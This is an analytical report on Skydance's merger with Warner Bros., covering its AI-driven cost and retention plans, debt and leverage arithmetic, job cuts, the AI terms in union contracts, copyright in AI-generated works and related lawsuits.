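Ellison also wants AI to personalise how people sign up, register and search, and to help keep them subscribed, Strange reports. For example, a service could show a new visitor a series that similar people like, or handle a search for "a funny crime series with short episodes". A model could also detect that a subscriber has almost stopped watching and suggest a new show before they cancel.

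A small drop in cancellations can add a lot of revenue. Suppose a service has 100 million subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and every month 5% cancel and 5 million people join. If AI reduced the cancellation rate to 4.5% and sign-ups stayed the same, the service would have about 4.7 million more subscribers after a year and would have taken in an extra $330 million. It would eventually settle at about 111 million subscribers and take in an extra $1.3 billion a year. Most of this would be profit, because the service would already have paid for the shows.

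However, cutting cancellations by a tenth is a lot to expect from better software, because viewers also cancel when a service has nothing they want to watch. Finance chief Dennis Cinelli said the series *Dutton Ranch*, the UFC and the football World Cup had brought Paramount+ new subscribers in the second quarter of 2026, its best quarter for retention so far. An analyst on the same call noted that Paramount's letter to shareholders credited live sport with strengthening retention.

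Skydance can measure the effect of AI quite easily by giving the new features to a random half of its subscribers and comparing cancellations. It hasn't published such a test. Outsiders will soon have less data because the company is about to stop reporting subscriber numbers every quarter, according to Manfredi's *Paramount Swings to $73 Million Profit in Q3* (2026).

中金在线 reports that management left extra revenue from better retention, higher revenue per subscriber, library licensing and sports advertising across the company's channels out of the savings plan. AI could therefore bring in a useful amount of money without adding to the $6 billion.

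### When the savings arrive

Management expects to reach 30% of the $6 billion savings target, about $1.8 billion, by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028. Ehsan describes the $1.8 billion as first-year savings, but 中金在线 explains that it is the annual run rate at the end of 2027, so Skydance will save less than that in 2027.

The next table assumes that the savings start from zero at the beginning of 2027 and grow steadily. EconoTimes reports that the cuts will cost about $4 billion in cash, 60–70% of it in 2027 and 2028.

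| Year | Yearly savings rate by December | Saved during the year | One-time costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.5–2.0 billion |
| 2028 | $4.2 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.4–1.3 billion |
| 2029 | $6.0 billion | $5.1 billion | Part of the remaining $1.2–1.6 billion |

On these assumptions, Skydance would save $9 billion over the three years and have $5 billion left after the one-time costs. In 2027 the plan would cost more than it saved. Skydance expects free cash flow that year to break even or better after paying for the cuts, so it may have almost nothing left to repay debt.

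### The savings built into the purchase price

When Paramount agreed to buy Warner, it described the $110 billion price as 7.5 times Warner's "fully synergized" 2026 EBITDA, meaning Warner's expected profit plus all the savings from the merger, as if the company had already made them. That puts the fully synergized EBITDA at about $14.7 billion.

If the price of 7.5 times EBITDA counts the full $6 billion of savings, Warner's own EBITDA was about $8.7 billion, close to what it earned in 2025. Without the savings, Paramount would have paid 12.7 times EBITDA. At 7.5 times, the savings would account for $45 billion of the price, or 41%.

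Buyers often present a price this way. It is reasonable if the savings are real, because the new owner keeps them every year. But Paramount had to pay the whole price in October 2026, three years before it expected to reach the full savings. It will also spend $4 billion to achieve them. Adding that to the price raises the multiple from 7.5 to 7.8.

### The debt and its interest

Skydance has $87 billion of gross debt and about $10 billion in cash, which leaves net debt of $77 billion. Ehsan says the purchase used $57 billion of new secured debt, which gives lenders a claim on particular assets if the company doesn't pay. That figure is $5 billion more than Paramount had raised when the merger closed, perhaps because it includes later borrowing.

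The company hasn't yet published full accounts for the merged business, so its current leverage can only be estimated. Paramount expected adjusted EBITDA of $3.9 billion in 2026, and Warner's was nearly $9 billion in 2025. Those figures add up to roughly $12.8 billion, which puts net leverage at about 6.0 times EBITDA, twice the target for the end of 2029. Warner's weak films could make the real figure somewhat higher.

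The yearly interest bill also has to be estimated. Skydance would pay about $5.8 billion if the $57 billion of new debt costs 7.5% a year and the other $30 billion costs 5%, or $4.9 billion if both rates are a percentage point lower. Interest could use up most or all of the $6 billion the company hopes to save.

Paying less interest might help Skydance more than using AI in film production. The company wants its finances to meet investment-grade credit standards, which would let it borrow at lower rates. Refinancing $60 billion of debt at a rate one percentage point lower would save $600 million a year, but the company would have to reduce its leverage first.

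### Reaching a leverage of 3.0

How much debt Skydance has to repay to reach its target depends on its adjusted EBITDA in 2029.

| Adjusted EBITDA in 2029 | Most net debt it could have at 3.0 | Repayment needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.8 billion (no savings or growth) | $38 billion | $39 billion |
| $18.8 billion (full savings, no growth) | $56 billion | $21 billion |
| $20 billion | $60 billion | $17 billion |
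| $22 billion | $66 billion | $11 billion |

The company's own forecasts imply adjusted EBITDA of about $20 billion by 2030. It expects revenue to grow by a mid-single-digit percentage each year and adjusted EBITDA to reach a mid-20s percentage of revenue. Paramount and Warner had combined revenue of about $67 billion. Three years of 5% growth would bring that to about $78 billion, a quarter of which is about $19 billion.

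Skydance would then need to repay roughly $17–20 billion by the end of 2029. With little or no spare cash in 2027, it would have to repay nearly all of it in 2028 and 2029, at $8–10 billion a year. Yet it expects free cash flow to pass $10 billion only by 2030. The company could meet the target if cash flow rises early or it sells a business, but a bad year for films or advertising would leave it little time to catch up.

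Skydance would have to convert 50% of its EBITDA into free cash flow to produce $10 billion from $20 billion, a much higher rate than Paramount recently forecast. In August, Paramount expected to turn at least 10% of its 2026 adjusted EBITDA, or about $390 million, into free cash flow before reorganisation costs. An analyst on the August call put those costs at $800 million, which would make free cash flow negative.

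Cinelli attributed the low figure partly to heavy spending on new films and series, and expected that spending to ease. Conversion should improve once output stops growing, but Skydance now wants to raise Warner's output as well, which could keep conversion low for longer.

### What cheaper production could add

Suppose Skydance spends $10 billion a year, about a third of its content budget, on making scripted films and series. The company hasn't published the real amount. Suppose also that it keeps every dollar AI saves, and that without AI it would have net debt of $60 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $20 billion. The table shows what AI would contribute at three rates of saving, which cover most of the forecasts for the industry.

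| Saving on production | Extra EBITDA a year | Extra debt this supports at 3.0 | Share of the $87 billion | Leverage instead of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.7% | 2.9 |
| 10% | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 3.4% | 2.9 |
| 20% | $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion | 6.9% | 2.7 |

The third column shows how much debt Skydance could keep while still meeting its target, not how much it would repay. If AI saved 10%, the company could owe $3 billion more at the end of 2029 than it could without those savings.

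A 10% saving on production costs would add a sixth to the $6 billion, and over several years it could repay a noticeable amount of debt. But it wouldn't cover a large shortfall in the merger savings. If the merger saved only $4 billion instead of $6 billion, AI would have to cut production costs by 20% to make up the difference.

Savings on production would also show up in profit later than in cash flow. Suppose AI saves $10 million on a $100 million film that Skydance shoots mostly in 2027 and releases in 2028. If 60% of the film's cost is charged against profit in the year of release, $6 million of the saving would show up in 2028 profit and the rest in later years.

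| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash saved | $7 million | $3 million | None | None |
| Increase in adjusted EBITDA | None | $6 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |

By the end of 2029, Skydance would have the full $10 million in cash, which it could use to reduce its debt. But the EBITDA that lenders look at for 2029 would include only $2.5 million from this film. Anything it shoots in 2029 and releases in 2030 would save cash without raising 2029 EBITDA. In November 2026, Ellison described the company's AI tools as being at an early stage, so they have perhaps two years to become useful on a large scale if they are to help much with the target.

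The same delay can make a good year look worse. In August, Cinelli warned that the cost of sports and new original series would reduce third-quarter streaming profit, even though revenue was growing.

### Repaying debt or making more films

Ellison wants to use cheaper production to take more risks on original films. The company has also told shareholders that its top priorities are growing the business and paying down debt. Skydance could take those risks and pay down debt over ten years, but money it spends on films in 2028 can't also go toward its debt that year.

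Suppose AI saves $1 billion on a year's production. If Skydance uses that money to repay debt at 6.5% interest, it saves $65 million a year. If it instead makes ten more films at $100 million each, its total production budget is the same as before. If those films return $1.1 billion after all other costs, Skydance makes $100 million and can repay the debt with the proceeds. But that money may not arrive until after 2029, and Skydance won't get all of it if the films fail.

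中金在线 reports that, until Skydance reaches its leverage target, it will use the cash left after investing in the business and paying the current dividend to reduce debt. The plan also includes an extra $300 million a year for American production, which the company promised regulators. Because investment comes before debt reduction, Ellison, who is responsible for allocating capital, can delay repayment by deciding that the business needs more investment.

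This freedom is limited because Skydance counts the $6 billion after reinvestment. If it saves $1 billion and spends that on something new, it has to find another $1 billion to meet the target. But the company decides what counts as reinvestment, and a larger film budget might not count because content is outside the plan.

Paramount's investors saw the same conflict in November 2025, when the company raised its expected merger savings by $1 billion but lowered its initial profit guidance by 12% because of content purchases. The analyst Mike Morris said this gave him "media merger déjà vu", according to TheWrap's *Paramount Stock Jumps Over 9% After First Earnings Post-Skydance Deal*. Paramount later did better than he feared, and by August 2026 it had raised its profit forecast for the year to between $3.8 billion and $3.9 billion while spending more on programming.

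### How investors reacted

Skydance's shares closed at $8.70 on 9 November, up 8.6%, before the company published its results. The shares fell 8.7% the next day to $7.94, according to EconoTimes' *Skydance Reports $87 Billion in Gross Debt After Warner Acquisition* (2026). Netflix fell about 2% and Disney slightly, so most of the drop was probably specific to Skydance. Moadel's *Skydance Sinks 9% as Warner Bros. Film Slump Overshadows Earnings Beat* (2026) attributes the drop to Warner's films and the debt.

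Warner's films could reduce fourth-quarter profit by up to $200 million compared with earlier expectations. *Digger*, one of its releases, opened in fifth place. AI would have to save 2% of the hypothetical $10 billion annual production budget to offset the full $200 million from that quarter.

Press accounts disagreed about whether third-quarter earnings beat expectations. Moadel said they did, while Manfredi's *Skydance Stock Sinks Over 8% After First Post-Merger Earnings Report* (2026) described them as lower than expected. They probably used different measures. Paramount earned 45 cents a share after its own adjustments but 6 cents under standard accounting rules, compared with the 20 cents analysts had expected under those rules. Revenue was just short of forecasts.

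Many analysts decided to wait for the merged company's accounts, but they had already lowered their forecasts. Ehsan reports that the average estimate of 2027 earnings fell from 82 cents a share to about 5 cents in thirty days. Much of the drop may reflect analysts adding the new shares and the interest on the new debt to their calculations, rather than a loss of confidence. Their average price target was still $9.15, above the market price.

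Management answered that it had already turned Paramount around. Kreiz said film was the only weak part of Warner's business when he arrived. Ellison said Skydance would approve films more selectively, as Paramount had, and promised more information at an investor day in the first half of 2027. Paramount's better results make this credible, but they don't prove that the method will work at Warner, which has its own franchises and filmmakers, and films in production that the previous management approved.

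The shares kept falling. InTickers' *Skydance Corporation (SKYD) Stock Analysis*, dated 22 November, used a price of $6.20, 22% below the price on the day after the results. The wider market may explain some of this fall, but $6.20 is below $6.61, the lowest analyst target Ehsan had reported less than two weeks earlier.

A low share price matters to the debt because selling new shares is another way to raise money. To raise $5 billion, Skydance would have to issue 417 million shares at $12 each, or 806 million at $6.20. The lower price would leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

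### Elon Musk and the Oracle fortune

Elon Musk has become an investor in Skydance, putting in about $1 billion, according to Goswami's *Elon Musk makes $1 billion investment in Ellison's Skydance* (2026), which broke the story on 22 October. CNBC then reported the same amount from its own source. Skydance declined to comment, Katz notes in *Elon Musk Invests $1 Billion in Skydance* (2026).

Musk invested at around the same time as others, including Laurene Powell Jobs, who sits on Skydance's board. Dina's *Elon Musk invests about $1bn in David Ellison’s Skydance* (2026) describes Musk's long friendship with Larry Ellison, who put $1 billion into Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 and once sat on Tesla's board. Musk may therefore have been returning a favour, though he might also expect to make money.

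The amount equals about 1% of Skydance's $87 billion debt, or roughly two months' interest at $5.8 billion a year. The cable billionaire John Malone, an outsider, predicted that Skydance and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, could make a larger deal, investing $8–10 billion in each other and perhaps distributing content together. Neither company had announced such a deal.

The Ellison family's money matters much more. Larry Ellison's $40.4 billion guarantee helped make Paramount's bid credible, and much of his wealth is in Oracle. Barmack points out that Oracle is spending billions on AI data centres, so the fortune behind Skydance depends on AI too.

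Larry Ellison guaranteed the money that shareholders would put in, not the company's debt, so Skydance's lenders can't use that guarantee to make him repay their loans. But they may expect the family to put in more money if the company gets into trouble, because the family would otherwise risk losing what it has already invested. Lenders have less reason to count on this when Oracle's shares are low, since the family would have to sell or borrow against more of them to raise the same amount.

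A fall in the AI market could therefore weaken Skydance's backers just when the company needed them. If AI tools turned out to be much less useful than people expect, Oracle would sell less computing and Skydance would save less on production and office work.

If companies build more data centres than customers need, the price of computing should fall. This would hurt Oracle, which sells computing, but make AI tools cheaper for Skydance. Cheaper video generation wouldn't replace the backing of an investor who has tens of billions of dollars, though, and Skydance's lenders would probably care more about the investor's lost fortune than about cheaper effects.

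## Jobs, union contracts, copyright and the court challenge

The Skydance employees most likely to lose their jobs work in offices, and the union contracts that regulate AI in film production don't cover most of them. The company began reducing its workforce of about 50,000 on 26 October, less than three weeks after the merger, with a one-time offer of voluntary buyouts (MyNewsLA, *Skydance Offers Some Employee Buyouts Following Warner Merger*, 2026). It also told staff to come to the office five days a week. When Paramount introduced the same rule in 2025, about 600 people took severance pay instead, so the new rule may reduce the workforce too.

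Few people seem to have accepted the buyouts. Inquisitr reports that fewer than 10% of those offered one at CBS News took it, including some *60 Minutes* staff. It also reports that the London bureau was among the most affected. Journalists have also left CNN. Across the company, only dozens of people had begun to leave by 3 December, according to Lang's *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs* (2026). Skydance also confirmed layoffs in the week of its November earnings call, Lang reported at the time, but it hasn't announced a total.

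The largest estimate of job cuts comes from an unnamed source, who told the *Los Angeles Times* that Skydance had signalled to investors it could cut up to 8,000 jobs, about half of Warner's workforce in the United States and Canada. Skydance denies ever giving a number. The *Los Angeles Times* expects the main layoffs in early 2027, while *Variety* expects them to begin within weeks.

Executives say most of the $6 billion in savings will come from areas other than staffing, and 8,000 job cuts would be consistent with that claim. If each job costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, cutting 8,000 would save $1.2 billion, a fifth of the target.

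Skydance doesn't seem to have blamed AI for any of the cuts. Most of the changes announced so far are typical of a merger. In November the company put Nickelodeon, Cartoon Network, Adult Swim and Warner's television animation studios under one executive, Michael Ouweleen. It will merge its two largest television studios in January. But the savings plan also includes using AI for office work, and the company hasn't disclosed how much it expects to save on labour.

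### Ellison's promises about jobs

On 21 September, Ellison told Paramount's staff that the merger would mean "more opportunity for our creatives, production crews and employees across the business". Opponents rallied outside the Paramount studio the next day, according to Manfredi and Fuster's *Paramount-Warner Bros. Closes in 2 Weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, the company warned employees of "difficult decisions that affect our workforce".

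Management says the company will grow. At the first staff meeting after the merger, Ellison said the two companies were not combining "to manage decline", Manfredi reported. More films should mean more work for crews, even if the offices shrink. The settlement with California supports this argument, because it sets a minimum of 30 films a year for five years and requires Skydance to keep both studio lots in Los Angeles, according to MyNewsLA's *Skydance Plans Broad Layoffs* (2026).

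The extra films probably won't create as many jobs as the company is reported to be cutting. Thirty films a year would be about 11 more than in 2025. If each employs 500 people for an average of four months, that equals about 1,800 full-time jobs, some of them abroad or with outside producers. Ellison could still keep his promise to production crews, but not the one to "employees across the business" if Skydance cuts anything like 8,000 jobs.

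Before the merger closed, the consulting firm CVL Economics estimated that the deal put 4,495 job-years at risk in Los Angeles County. A job-year is one full-time job for one year, so the figure could mean 4,495 people out of work for a year or about 1,500 for three years. Some press reports wrongly describe it as 4,500 lost jobs. The local industry had already lost an estimated 57,000 jobs in four years.

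Ellison has also promised that AI will never replace artists. No Skydance artist is known to have lost a job to AI, but the promise, unlike the union contracts, isn't legally binding.

### What the union contracts require

The big studios negotiate as a group with each union. Writers, actors and directors agreed to new four-year contracts in 2026, while crews and animation artists are still under three-year contracts from 2024.

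| Workers | Contract ends | Main AI terms | Protection against job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 1 May 2030 | Studios must disclose generated text and can't force writers to use AI | Minimum number of writers on most series |
| Actors | 30 June 2030 | Consent and pay for digital replicas; negotiation over invented performers | Some extras must be human; limits on invented performers |
| Directors | 30 June 2030 | The director controls AI-generated footage | A person must do the director's job |
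| Crew | 31 July 2027 | Studios may use AI but must negotiate over its effects if the union asks | Nobody has to write prompts that displace a covered colleague |
| Animation artists | 31 July 2027 | Notice and consultation | No guarantee of jobs |

A studio can generate a draft script with AI and hire a writer to improve it. But under terms the writers won in 2023, it has to pay the writer as if the draft didn't exist, instead of paying the lower fee for a rewrite. This removes much of the saving. The studio must also tell the writer that the draft came from AI, and it can't require the writer to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*.

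The 2026 contract keeps these terms and adds a requirement that companies notify the Writers Guild of America (WGA) if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The WGA can ask to discuss payment, but it can't veto the licence, and the contract doesn't guarantee writers any of the money.

Actors and directors won similar notice rules. The actors' rule applies when a studio sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a publicly available system. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, from the law firm Jackson Lewis, describes the writers' rule in much the same way. Skydance is developing its own AI tools, and training them on its own library probably wouldn't trigger either rule.

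### Digital replicas and invented performers

A digital replica is a computer-generated version of a real performer's face or voice. According to *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a studio must normally ask an actor at least 48 hours before scanning them to make one. The studio also needs the actor's consent again for each new project, and must usually pay them again.

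The 2026 contract closes several gaps in these rules. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the main changes:

- Studios can now make a replica from ordinary film footage without scanning anyone. The actor has the same rights over it as over a scanned one.
- If a studio uses a replica made outside its own productions, it must pay at least the daily minimum. It also owes residuals, the payments actors receive when a film is reused, if a human performance would have earned them.
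- Studios need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. This applies only to productions that start filming from July 2027, so it doesn't restrict the dubbing of Skydance's older series.
- Studios can't use replicas during a strike if the actor could have refused the work.
- A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same obligations. This could matter if Skydance sells a business to reduce its debt.

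The contract also restricts "Synthetics", generated performers who look human but aren't based on an identifiable person. A studio can't use one in a role that a human would otherwise play unless the Synthetic adds "significant additional value". The studio must also notify the union and negotiate first, and show that a replica of a real actor wouldn't do. If the studio breaks these rules, an arbitrator can award more than a human actor would have earned.

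TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the parties didn't define "significant additional value". Studios had rejected a simpler idea, a fee equal to a human actor's pay. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that the uncertainty will deter studios, and expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month. A delay that long would be serious for a television series but minor for a film with a two-year schedule. Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the actors who voted approved the contract, though turnout was only about 19%.

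### Directors, crews and animation artists

The Directors Guild's 2026 contract renews the rule that a person must do its members' work and gives directors control over AI-generated footage, according to DGA (2026). This should give a director some say over AI-generated versions of a film that a studio shows to test audiences, though it may not help if executives commission those versions before they hire the director. Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios* adds that studios will pay for a programme to improve directors' AI skills.

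Crews have weaker protection. Their union, IATSE, accepted in 2024 that producers may use AI. In the *2024-2027 IA Basic Agreement*, producers agree to negotiate over the effects on workers if the union asks. The agreement also gives more trades the older clauses on technological change, which typically provide for retraining or severance pay. But a studio can temporarily test an AI system on a real production without triggering those clauses.

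Under the agreement, employees also don't have to write AI prompts that would displace a worker covered by the contract, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal*. The rule doesn't appear to stop a studio from buying the finished result from an outside company.

Animation artists can't refuse to use generative AI or prevent studios from training models on their work, according to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*. The Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024) reports that some of the artists' negotiators opposed the 2024 contract because they thought it wouldn't prevent job losses. A study the guild helped commission had estimated that AI could eliminate 62,000 entertainment jobs within three years.

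Voice actors are better protected than the artists who draw their characters. Under SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025), a producer had to notify the union and negotiate before generating any voice with AI, including one for a talking animal. Members approved new four-year contracts in October 2026, according to Ray's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026).

None of these contracts covers most visual effects artists, although AI could save the most money on effects. Studios buy much of this work from outside companies, many of them in Canada, Britain and India. If Skydance needs fewer hours of effects work, it can order less, and the layoffs will happen at those companies.

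The crew and animation contracts expire in July 2027, when Skydance expects to be in the middle of its cuts. Both unions will probably ask for stronger AI terms, and a strike would make it harder for Skydance to release 30 films a year.

### A stadium scene with 2,000 spectators

Suppose a Skydance film needs 2,000 people in a stadium. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) says the actors' contract covers the first 85 extras on a large film, and the studio must fill those places with humans rather than replicas. Hochfeld's *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (2026) notes that the number for television rose from 25 to 26 in 2026. Each covered extra earns at least $231 for an eight-hour day, so 85 cost about $20,000 a day before overtime and benefits.

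| What the studio does | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| Hires 85 extras and copies them to fill the other seats | Allowed if the studio gives notice, has a business reason for scanning them and gets their consent |
| Hires 30 extras and uses replicas for the rest | Forbidden, because replicas can't fill the 85 places |
| Makes the copies from footage of the extras, without a scan | Allowed, with the same rights for the extras as if it had scanned them |
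| Uses the copies again in a sequel | Requires new consent and usually another payment |
| Hires 85 extras and generates tiny, unrecognisable figures for the distant seats | Probably allowed |
| Generates a spectator who shouts a line in close-up | Requires notice, negotiation and "significant additional value" |

The distant figures are harder to classify than the spectator in close-up. The rule on Synthetics covers generated figures that give a clear impression of being a human performer, and a figure a few pixels tall in the top row of a stadium hardly gives that impression. The union could make a stronger case about clearly visible faces.

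Generating the other 1,915 spectators would save up to $287,000 a day, minus the cost of the effects, if the studio would otherwise have hired them all as extras at $150 a day. Few studios would have hired that many people. Studios have used software to create crowds for more than 20 years, so AI would mostly replace the work of effects artists. A studio can also film a real crowd at a match, and the 2026 contract makes this easier by automatically granting waivers for large crowds that nobody is directing.

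### Copyright in generated characters

Skydance's franchises are valuable because other companies can't copy them without permission. American copyright protects only what a person creates. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a machine can't be an author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

That case involved an image whose owner named the machine as its only author. Film production raises a harder question, because people choose the prompts and select the results. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone, however detailed, don't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. But it recognises copyright in what a person adds, such as a drawing that remains visible in the generated image, later editing, or the way someone arranges generated pictures.

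The Office applies this strictly. Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to produce *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He also edited the image, but the Office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the generated parts. Allen sued the Office in 2024.

Copyright protection for a new robot character would depend on how the studio designed it. If an artist draws the robot and AI turns the drawing into a realistic image, copyright protects the artist's design, including in the finished image. If a producer types a description into an AI tool and picks the best of 50 results, the robot's appearance may have no copyright protection. Another company could then sell lookalike toys, though trademark law might offer some protection once the character became famous.

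Copyright would still protect the rest of the film, including the human-written script, the filmed performances and the editing, so nobody else could legally sell copies of it. Existing franchises are also fairly safe. Warner's DC Comics owns Superman, and an AI-generated picture of him doesn't cancel its rights in the character.

The main risk is therefore to new characters. Ellison wants AI to make original films affordable, and a successful original is worth most if it becomes a franchise. Skydance can solve this cheaply by paying artists to design the important characters and keeping their drawings as evidence. This gives the company a financial reason to keep some artists, but designing a robot takes far fewer people than animating it in 500 shots.

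### Warner's suit against Midjourney

Warner Bros. Discovery sued the image-generation company Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles on 4 September 2025. Disney and Universal had filed a similar suit in June. Warner alleged that Midjourney had copied its films and series to train its models, and that subscribers could then generate characters such as Batman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo. It also alleged that even a general request for a superhero battle could produce DC characters.

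Midjourney argues that training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, and that users are responsible for what they generate. There is no sign of a judgment or settlement, so the suit is probably still open. Skydance now owns the Warner companies that filed the suit and can decide whether to continue it.

Two 2025 rulings on language models gave AI companies some support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors presented too little evidence of harm to their sales, and suggested that better evidence could lead to a different result. The strongest part of Warner's claim is that a model produced recognisable copies of famous characters, which neither case involved.

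Warner asked for up to $150,000 for each work Midjourney infringed. Even 1,000 works at that rate would bring in $150 million, less than two weeks of Skydance's estimated interest payments. A ruling that AI companies need licences could be worth much more, because Skydance owns a lot of film and television that those companies might want to use.

The studios have also challenged Chinese companies. In September 2025, Warner joined Disney and Universal in suing MiniMax, which makes the video generator Hailuo. In February 2026, Paramount and Warner each demanded that ByteDance stop its Seedance video model from copying their characters.

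### Using AI while suing AI companies

In its answer to Disney and Universal's lawsuit, Midjourney said that dozens of its subscribers had email addresses at the two companies, and accused the studios of profiting from the same kind of training they were suing over. The accusation could also apply to Skydance if its staff or suppliers use models trained on films without permission.

The studios respond that they object to copying, not to AI. When Disney sued, its chief lawyer, Horacio Gutierrez, said the company was optimistic about AI as a creative tool but that "piracy is piracy". A studio can use AI to remove a wire from its own shot and sue a company that sells pictures of its characters without contradicting itself.

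This distinction works well for the models' output but less well for their training. Many developers of video models don't disclose all their training data. If Skydance buys one of these models, it may be relying on the fair-use argument that Warner's lawyers reject. Skydance could ask for a model trained on licensed material or train one on its own library, but Lionsgate reportedly found its own library too small for that.

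Skydance would gain something whichever side won on training. If Midjourney lost, AI tools would probably become more expensive, but Skydance could charge AI companies to train on its library. If Midjourney won, the tools would be legally safer to use and Skydance could still sue over generated copies of its characters, but it would find training licences harder to sell. Skydance might prefer courts to allow training but forbid recognisable copies, unless it expects to earn more from licences than it would save on tools.

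### The consumers' antitrust suit

Consumers who had tried to block the Warner merger refiled their suit in federal court in California in November, according to Manfredi's *Skydance Sued Again* (2026). They want the court to undo that merger and the 2025 merger between Paramount and Skydance Media. They cite the $6 billion of cuts, changes at DC and the plan to combine HBO Max with Paramount+. Skydance doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the refiled suit.

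American law lets private parties challenge a merger even after the government has allowed it, but courts almost never order a company to undo one at their request. The best-known exception is *Steves and Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021), in which an appeals court upheld an order to sell a door-parts factory. Separating two film studios, two streaming services and dozens of television channels would be far more complicated.

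The $6 billion savings target may not help the consumers' case much. Antitrust law protects competition, so they would need to show that the merger is likely to raise prices or reduce quality or choice. Closing a duplicate payroll department does none of these. Cuts to programming would be better evidence, but the target doesn't include content, and Skydance could point to its legal commitment to release 30 films a year.

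The streaming plan probably helps the consumers' case more. HBO Max and Paramount+ used to compete for subscribers, and a single owner has less reason to keep both prices low. Skydance could reply that it plans to offer a discounted bundle and that it still competes with Netflix and Disney. If the company later closes the separate services, subscribers who want only HBO's dramas might have to pay for Paramount's football as well.
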